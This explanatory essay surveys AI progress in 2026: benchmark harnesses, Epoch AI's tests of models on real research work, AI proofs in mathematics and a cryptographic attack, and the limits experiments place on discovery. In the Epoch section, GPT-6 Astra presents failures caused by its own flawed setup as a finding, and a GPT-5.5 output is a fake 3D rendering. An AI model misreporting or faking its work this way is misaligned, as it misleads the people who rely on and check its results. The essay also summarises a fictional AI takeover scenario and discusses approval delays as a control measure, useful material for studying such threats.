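The rise from 7.78 to 99.95 percent exaggerates the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 because the two models took the test with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of the conversation. The technology news site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared GPT-5.6 in the standard harness with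 Astra in the adapter. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, which is still eight times the score of GPT-5.6, released less than two months earlier.

ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness used for each score, so small differences between the leaders mean little, though larger ones probably mean something. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on the harder ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to find the examples itself, Sonnet scored 72.4 percent and Inkling 2.6 percent. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from given examples without being good at finding them.

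Developers may also have trained their models on games like these. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit by testing models on private games that are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of varied games to train on, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had raised a related worry by June, that defining intelligence through one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring only an aptitude for such puzzles.

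The test also differs from Chollet's ratio because the number of actions reflects a player's experience of the game but not the player's priors, which also belong in the denominator. A language model has far more knowledge than any person. The games' designers tried to make that knowledge useless, but they can't have removed every advantage, such as having read a great deal about how games work. Astra's efficiency therefore doesn't prove that it turns knowledge and experience into skill better than people do. This matters less for forecasting how soon such a model could solve something new, because the model would already have the knowledge when it started.

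ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, they always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite end. A chemist, by contrast, has to cope with contaminated samples and instruments that drift, and may spend a year on the wrong question before realizing it.

### Adapting without changing the model

A model can adapt by using information in its context, the text and images it can take into account at one time. If the context contains the results of its last ten moves, the model can use them to choose the eleventh, although its weights (the internal numbers set by training) stay the same.

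*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports an early demonstration of fast learning by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Researchers trained the agent on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, where the rules for combining objects varied and were often hidden. The agent got several tries at each task and could remember its earlier tries, so it could do better by experimenting first and using the results later. The researchers then froze the agent's weights and gave it tasks it had never seen. It improved over a handful of tries, about as quickly as people did.

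The agent could do this only in its own kind of world, and only after enormous practice there. The general-purpose models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 can also write, program and do mathematics. Other researchers have built experimentation into the software around a model. *Schema* (2026), for example, presents an agent that explores an unknown environment by inferring a program that describes it.

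Learning in context is fast, since a single surprising result can change the model's next action. But each step takes more computation as the record of the session grows, and eventually the record no longer fits in the context window. A frame in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, so 250 frames contain over a million. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned unless that has been saved.

Notes and tools can preserve what a model learns after a session ends. In the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the moves it planned to make. ARC Prize also tested it in a more advanced setup where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.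 Writing notes and programs takes longer than remembering a result, but a thousand copies of the model could use the files the next day.

The weakness of notes is that a model has to know what will be worth remembering. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent with its notes alone and 98.6 percent in the adapter. It still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping track of its earlier work evidently helped much more than thinking harder about each move. On the runs that succeeded in both harnesses, the adapter also took a little over a quarter of the time and used half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

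OpenAI had already made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company attributed the model's 7.8 percent score to a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly, and a test in which each company chose its own software would be hard to interpret.

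Software can also supply the adaptation that a model lacks. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the people who designed the harness, who did not help with the second game.

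### Learning that lasts

The remaining way to adapt is to change the model's weights through further training. Entrants in the ARC competitions do this on a small scale with test-time training. If a puzzle comes with three examples, a program can hide the answer to one and train the network to predict it from the other two. It can then repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies before attempting the real question. In 2020, the winning entry solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* credits test-time training with raising the best competition score to 53.5 percent by 2024. The 2025 winner used it, together with artificial practice puzzles, to reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

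Updating a small model's weights for a small, clearly specified task takes little compute. Doing the same for a large model in use is harder, because every update requires training as well as answering, the model may learn the wrong lesson from a handful of examples, and learning a new task can make it worse at old ones. A developer has to mix in older material and test the model again before trusting it. But the knowledge lasts for as long as the developer keeps the new weights, and it takes up no room in the context.

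None of the ARC-AGI-3 results show continual learning, in which a model gets better at its job over months by learning from its earlier work, without forgetting how to do everything else. Models carry knowledge from one level to the next, but each game has its own mechanics and most people finish one in minutes. Scores jumped between March and September because new models came out, none of which had to keep learning after its release.

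People have a larger advantage in games that reward long practice. The research group Epoch AI tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards while climbing a tower. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of games and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players.

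The original game is nearly a decade old, and the models had probably been trained on a lot of advice about it, so the researchers also tried its sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Astra won 35 percent of games at that setting, while top players won about 95 percent. Astra clearly doesn't depend entirely on old advice. But these results compare a model with people who have practised for a long time, so they don't show which would learn faster from the same hundred games.

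### A test on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested whether six models could do its staff's work. It gave them 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt without help. Epoch scored the results by what share of its requirements for human work they met.

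Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with a score of 65 percent. They warned that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the unmet requirements may be the hard ones, and a person who handed in such work would have to revise it. For one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup.

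Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November and graded their work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

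That last result helps explain why Epoch grades by hand. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge shares the limitations of the AI workers it grades. For example, a grader had to open the project and inspect the geometry to expose a fake 3D rendering by GPT-5.5. An AI judge that can't reliably use the software won't do that. But hand grading limits Epoch to a few tasks, judged by people with firm views on how their own work should look.

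GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but trails Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, which is a reason not to read too much into ARC-AGI-3. Learning a game's rules from scratch is apparently a different ability from deciding which experiment is worth running or noticing that a result looks wrong.

Epoch's test doesn't directly measure adaptation speed, because Epoch's employees developed their standards over months or years, while each model had a single attempt. A fairer comparison would give a model and a new employee the same corrections for three months and measure which improved more. Still, relying on a first attempt is a serious weakness in a system meant to solve new problems, because first attempts at such problems will usually fail.

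### Whether the weakness will last

One could conclude from these results that a future system will outperform every chemist on familiar problems but still be mediocre at finding a new approach. *ARC-AGI-3* offers a reason to expect this, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. For a problem that nobody has solved, a model may have neither. If so, more of the current training could keep improving skill in well-understood fields without helping much in others.

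But predictions of lasting weakness in adaptation have a poor recent record. In the spring of 2026, the same paper placed highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation well out of reach. By September, a model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. This removed one of the main pieces of evidence for the paper's claim but didn't refute all of it, because paradigm-shifting innovation is far more demanding than a 20-minute game. Progress on real work may also be quick. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Fable's score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 percent between two versions that appeared about ten weeks apart, while Astra's stayed at 65.

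How much AI could speed up a fix for this weakness depends on the kind of research the fix requires. Better storage of a model's earlier work, more varied practice environments and weight updates that take less compute are largely engineering problems with measurable results. Epoch found models strongest on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, so they could already help with these problems. If continual learning instead requires a new idea, a model that reuses existing ideas will contribute less where help matters most. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No" for AI research as a whole. That answer doesn't settle how fast the weakness could disappear, because people might supply the missing idea and leave the months of implementation and testing to AI.

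A superhuman system might also succeed without learning efficiently. If it needed ten times as many attempts as a chemist but could make a hundred at once, it might still finish first. This works only when the attempts don't depend on one another. Suppose the battery problem would take a chemist 400 month-long experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. The chemist would need about 33 years. A system that reduced the number of experiments by the same proportion as Astra reduced its moves would need 193, which would still take 16 years.

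## What happened in mathematics and cryptography in 2026

Research in pure mathematics requires only an argument, not month-long experiments, and a computer can check an argument written in a suitable formal language. There are also thousands of precisely stated problems that mathematicians have never solved, so a model that solves one can't have copied the answer. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous of these. That makes mathematics the closest real case of AI going beyond anything a human teacher could show it.

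### From contest puzzles to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, several AI models each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Contestants have to write full proofs. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon. But Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, so solving them didn't prove that AI could do research.

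In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in 18 pages. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). A later version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that the paper could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it from scratch because nobody had yet added it to Lean's library.

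Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade four AI systems' answers to ten research problems, in a project called First Proof. Between them, the systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

By July, Anthropic's Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a function made of polynomials takes in several numbers, returns the same number of them, and changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it takes little more than computing a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force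 search would have been very unlikely to find it.

The pace then picked up. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented work by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. People and the model wrote up the arguments together, and the model translated each one into Lean. In September, OpenAI announced that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced a similar result for simpler fluid equations the day before. The Navier–Stokes question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

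On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

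One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important zeros of a function called the zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros limit how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard formula. If no zero has a real part above θ, the formula's error is at most roughly x^θ. The 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to prove this for any number below 1. Human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

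Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude followed with a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result allows the formula's estimate of that number to be off by up to 100 trillion, and the November result allows it to be off by up to 100 million.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the search for this proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. There is no version that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called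 an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026).

### How unusual was 2026?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early December, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. This gives a fixed set of problems to count from, whereas a list of famous successes can make any year look extraordinary. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

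Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the average for 1992 to 2025. The comparison probably understates how hard the work was, because the problems people had already solved were presumably among the easier ones. But counting mentions favours old, famous and precisely stated problems, which may suit AI unusually well. The rate can't last much more than another year, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are left.

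Only a minority of AI's successes were counterexamples. This matters because a counterexample can be a single lucky find, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

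Other measures are less clear. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also uses older lists of open problems, but calls this a crude metric. It considers the acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to benchmark. Even the record from before AI can mislead. On a website that tracks Erdős's problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that in some cases someone had merely rediscovered a solution that was years old.

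### The other 3,600 problems

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it tried.

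OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that works longer on each question. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. The average excludes failed attempts, so it understates the computing needed to get each result. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the model needed about 32 hours for each published result and 51 for each full solution.

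The figures are almost no help in estimating how long the remaining 3,628 problems would take to solve. A 9 percent success rate could mean that the model has a 9 percent chance of solving each problem every time it tries, in which case ten tries at each would solve about 62 percent of them. It could also mean that the model can solve 9 percent of the problems and can't solve the rest, in which case ten thousand more tries would add nothing.

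The truth is presumably in between, since more effort evidently helps with some problems. OpenAI says that the October result on the zeta function didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. They also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45 percent success rate using large swarms of agents. Extra computing could explain the difference, but so could an easier set of problems.

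Better models also help. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. One guess, in a comment that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, was that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures it attempted. According to the same comment, OpenAI had tried the Millennium problems and failed. AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's collection of open research questions. Yet in September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems in 88 hours. In August, a forecaster could have argued equally well that a solution was weeks away or decades away.

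A failure rate of 91 percent is not a poor result on problems that had defeated everyone who tried them before, but it suggests that it is hard to predict how long a superhuman system will need for a particular problem. A guess of "a few hours" for every problem on OpenAI's list would have been right about one time in eleven at best, even in a field with no experiments to wait for.

### A broken signature scheme and fifty calculations

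HAWK was a candidate for a United States standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist even quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

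Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work of breaking it by a factor of about 18 quintillion, from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. At a cost of nearly $1,700 an hour, the model was probably following many lines of attack at once rather than working in a single conversation. The researcher's instructions also mattered. Willison quotes one that told the model not to look for low-hanging fruit, because "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings".

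In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The test shows that AI can now cheaply do calculations that would take an expert up to a day, when the question is well defined. It doesn't show whether Astra can solve open problems, because the researchers already had answers to these.

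| Result | What the AI used | Human effort before |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | 60 hours, about $100,000 | Two years of expert review |
| Ten results, August | At most about $2,000 each | No main progress for at least a decade |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 88 hours | A prize problem since 2000 |
| October results | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average | Often decades |
| TheoPhysEval, October | Under $3 each | A day or less for an expert |

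The two kinds of effort aren't strictly comparable. Nobody worked on HAWK full time for two years, and a problem can stay open for decades mainly because few people try it. The AI figures also leave out the cost of training the models. But a company that has trained a model can run it on the next problem at the prices in the table, whereas a new mathematician needs many years of education.

### Unusually favourable conditions

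Mathematics may be the field where AI can most easily surpass the people it learned from, in large part because answers can be checked. Developers can train a model by rewarding proofs that pass a checker, as they rewarded earlier programs for winning at Go. Users can also have a model attempt a problem a thousand times and keep only the proof that passes. A false proof only wastes some computing, so mistakes are less dangerous than in a field like bridge design, where a false theory could kill someone.

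Even with a Lean proof, experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This can be much easier than reading the proof. The formal statement of the October result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. A result without a Lean proof needs expert readers, and there are far too few experts to read 722 papers at once.

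Mathematicians also don't need a laboratory. In the 88 hours that OpenAI's model spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, a chemist would have completed about an eighth of a month-long battery experiment.

The model could also draw on an enormous written record. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose responses appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in the model's solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues describe the zeta function paper in similar terms. The paper introduces a new tool but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. A model that has read most of mathematics may find many such combinations that no specialist would think of. It would find fewer in a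 field where people have written less down.

The model does more than rearrange what people already know. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and the model's proof about it depends on two other new theorems from the same release. Four of the October papers cite the zeta function result. So AI has begun to build on its own discoveries, which a system without teachers would have to do. Its errors can carry over too, since a mistake in either of the two theorems would leave a hole in the proof about Hilbert's problem.

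People still supplied the questions. Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are becoming scarce, even though anyone can invent unlimited bad ones, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi. A good problem leads to further insights and is hard enough to teach something without being hopeless. Choosing one takes judgement that a proof checker can't provide.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

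In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that mathematics is a preview of what AI will do to AI research. He says models solve mathematical problems by combining great persistence with ideas from many neighbouring fields, and he thinks much of the progress in AI has come about in the same way. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but many researchers had already seen the value of its central idea, attention. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that tried every promising combination of known ideas might therefore find many improvements that people have missed.

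Patel quotes a sceptic, the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, but concedes that AI has been best at results that are easy to verify, such as counterexamples. Judging by djbinder's figures, Patel conceded too much, at least about counterexamples.

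Many mathematicians would agree with Ord that proofs are only part of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the new ideas in them would find some.

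Patel argues that AI's weakness at producing understanding matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to know why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. If a model tries a thousand methods and one of them makes training 5 percent more efficient, the company benefits even if nobody can explain why it works.

A better objection is that AI research lacks anything as reliable as a proof checker. Cindy Wu, whose reply Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that someone has to define a score before a system can improve it. According to Wu, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar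 video game. Patel adds that methods developed on narrow tasks often work on others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and both proved useful almost everywhere.

Patel's argument is more convincing for the parts of AI research that developers can already measure well, such as making training cheaper. Even there, testing an idea means training a model, which is slower and less conclusive than checking a proof. Wu's objection is stronger for abilities that nobody knows how to score. A model could become much better at predicting text without becoming any better at noticing that a chemical sample is contaminated. Epoch AI's tests on real work also support Wu's objection, since the models did worst at the parts of research that required judging which findings mattered.

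The results of 2026 show that AI can be original when people give it a precise question and a way to check the answer. The same general-purpose models did this in several areas of mathematics and in cryptography, so the ability isn't limited to one kind of problem. But Patel admits that GPT-6 still can't take over editing the podcast's videos, even though it can solve Millennium problems, so success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other work. Patel expects the gains to spread indirectly, through AI that improves the methods for training AI.

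One measure of progress Patel suggests is to train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how quickly it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. This would test much more than proof, because the model would have to work out for itself that there was a problem to solve. In 1700 nobody had noticed the small irregularity in Mercury's orbit that the theory would explain, and the geometry Einstein used did not exist.

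## How experiments and the physical world limit speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a good enough mind could arrive at general relativity from much less than people knew in 1700. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence available to him.

### The case for needing little evidence

The story takes place on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each becomes either brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They study them for ten years and conclude that they may form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow every ten years, and physicists use them to work out the laws of that other universe.

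The senders, who stand for us, turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who are running Earth as a simulation. The people of Earth, who stand for an AI, get onto the senders' internet and persuade someone to mix some vials that arrived by post, which builds the first of several generations of tiny machines. The whole takeover lasts three days in the senders' time.

The argument behind the story has five premises:

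1. People extract only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but 30 perfectly informative bits would pick out one hypothesis in a billion. A webcam image contains millions of bits.
2. The laws of physics are simple enough for a good mind to think of them with little prompting. Bernhard Riemann invented curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them.
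3. More thinking can therefore make up for fewer observations.
4. A fast AI would have plenty of time to think, because the outside world would seem to it almost to stand still.
5. Once it understood the physics, it would need only a little help from people before it could build tools that work at its own speed.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

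The first premise is sound, and better reasoning can save a lot of time. Suppose there are a billion hypotheses and one observation arrives each month. A reasoner that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation gets down to one in 30 months, while a reasoner that rules out only a quarter needs about 72 months.

The third premise is weaker, even within the story. After ten years of thought, the physicists still had two leading theories and had to wait for new data to choose between them. The second picture ruled out one, and the third forced a major revision of the other.

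### What thought can't replace

A video of a falling apple has the same problem. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is about a nanometre, the width of a few atoms, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. A superintelligence could think of general relativity while watching the video, but it couldn't determine from the video which theory was right.

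Yudkowsky accepts that an observation carries no information about anything it doesn't correlate with. No amount of footage of apples would show whether a particular molecule damages the human liver. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

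Chaotic systems set another limit, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, and an AI couldn't get the same improvement from the old measurements, however long it thought about them. This limit may matter less for invention than for forecasting, since engineers can often choose designs that don't behave chaotically.

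Some problems are also too large to compute. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, which would take infinite computing power. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. A computer that checked a billion billion every second would need 32 million years to check them all. A good chemist ignores almost all of them, and a superhuman AI could ignore even more, but only by relying on regularities that somebody has already discovered.

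Finally, experiments take time. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Yudkowsky's fifth premise is meant to address this, since an AI with its own tiny, fast machines would no longer have to wait for people. But the characters in the story build their first machines without any failed attempts. This isn't absurd, since they had worked out the other universe's physics and practised in simulations, but it leaves out most of what engineers spend their time on.

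### How much better judgement can save

A superhuman researcher could still save a lot of time by choosing better experiments. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, built a simple model to estimate how much. A researcher faces a pool of untested hypotheses, and a share r of them are productive, meaning that testing one would lead to progress. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise, the researcher picks one at random. The chance that the next test is productive is

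π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it. The "intelligence multiplier" is how many times sooner the better researcher can expect to reach the next productive test:

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Luuk gives a superintelligence a β of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 95 percent and 55 percent, so M is only 1.7. If 5 percent are productive, the chances are 90.5 percent and 14.5 percent, and M is 6.2. As r approaches zero, M approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Good judgement therefore helps most when few hypotheses are productive. A larger pool with the same share of productive hypotheses means more work for both researchers but doesn't change M.

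Luuk then simulated searches through 100 real hypotheses, some of which a researcher could test only after confirming others. Most scenarios also included "noise", hypotheses that never lead anywhere. In two scenarios, ten important steps required approval, so those steps took 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Known at start | Noise per real hypothesis | Time per test | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Multiplier |
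|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Nearly finished, noisy | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital case, approvals add 41 units of time to the superintelligence's work and 56 to the ordinary researcher's. The superintelligence becomes nearly five times slower because it had so little other work to do, while the ordinary researcher slows by only about 60 percent. The superintelligence still finishes in about a third of the ordinary researcher's time. Luuk concludes that compulsory delays at important steps are a good safeguard against very capable AI.

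The growth in what a superintelligence could do in the physical world, which Luuk calls a "slow explosion", would not seem slow to a chemist. If each physical test took a month, the ordinary researcher would need more than seven years and the superintelligence ten months.

The ceiling of nine comes from the values Luuk chose for β, which nobody has measured for real scientists. With a β of 0.009 for the weaker researcher, the ceiling is 100, and the multiplier in the physical scenario without approvals is 55. In the model, choosing a hypothesis takes no time, so speed of thought has no effect. A superintelligence also can't make the tests faster or more informative, though that may be the most valuable thing it could do.

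### Parallel, better-designed and simulated experiments

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 additives makes a battery last longer, and each test takes a month. Testing one additive at a time could take 83 years, while testing all 1,000 at once would take a month. A clever experimenter could also finish in a month using only ten batteries. The experimenter would number the additives in binary, then put every additive whose first digit is 1 into the first battery, every additive whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. The batteries that last longer would show which digits of the working additive's number are 1, and so identify it.

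The example shows how many tests a well-designed experiment can save, although in practice some of the 500 additives mixed in one battery would interfere with others. Luuk argues that more informative tests would reduce the number needed by only a constant factor, which the multiplier already covers. But in the battery example the saving grows with the number of additives, and 20 batteries would be enough for a million of them.

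Luuk's better reply is that someone has to validate a new method before relying on it, and that validation happens at the old speed. Later experiments could then be much faster, which Luuk says the simulation doesn't capture. Running experiments in parallel doesn't make any one test finish sooner, so it helps little when each step depends on the last.

Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to measure one by one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a drug developer needs to know much more than a protein's shape.

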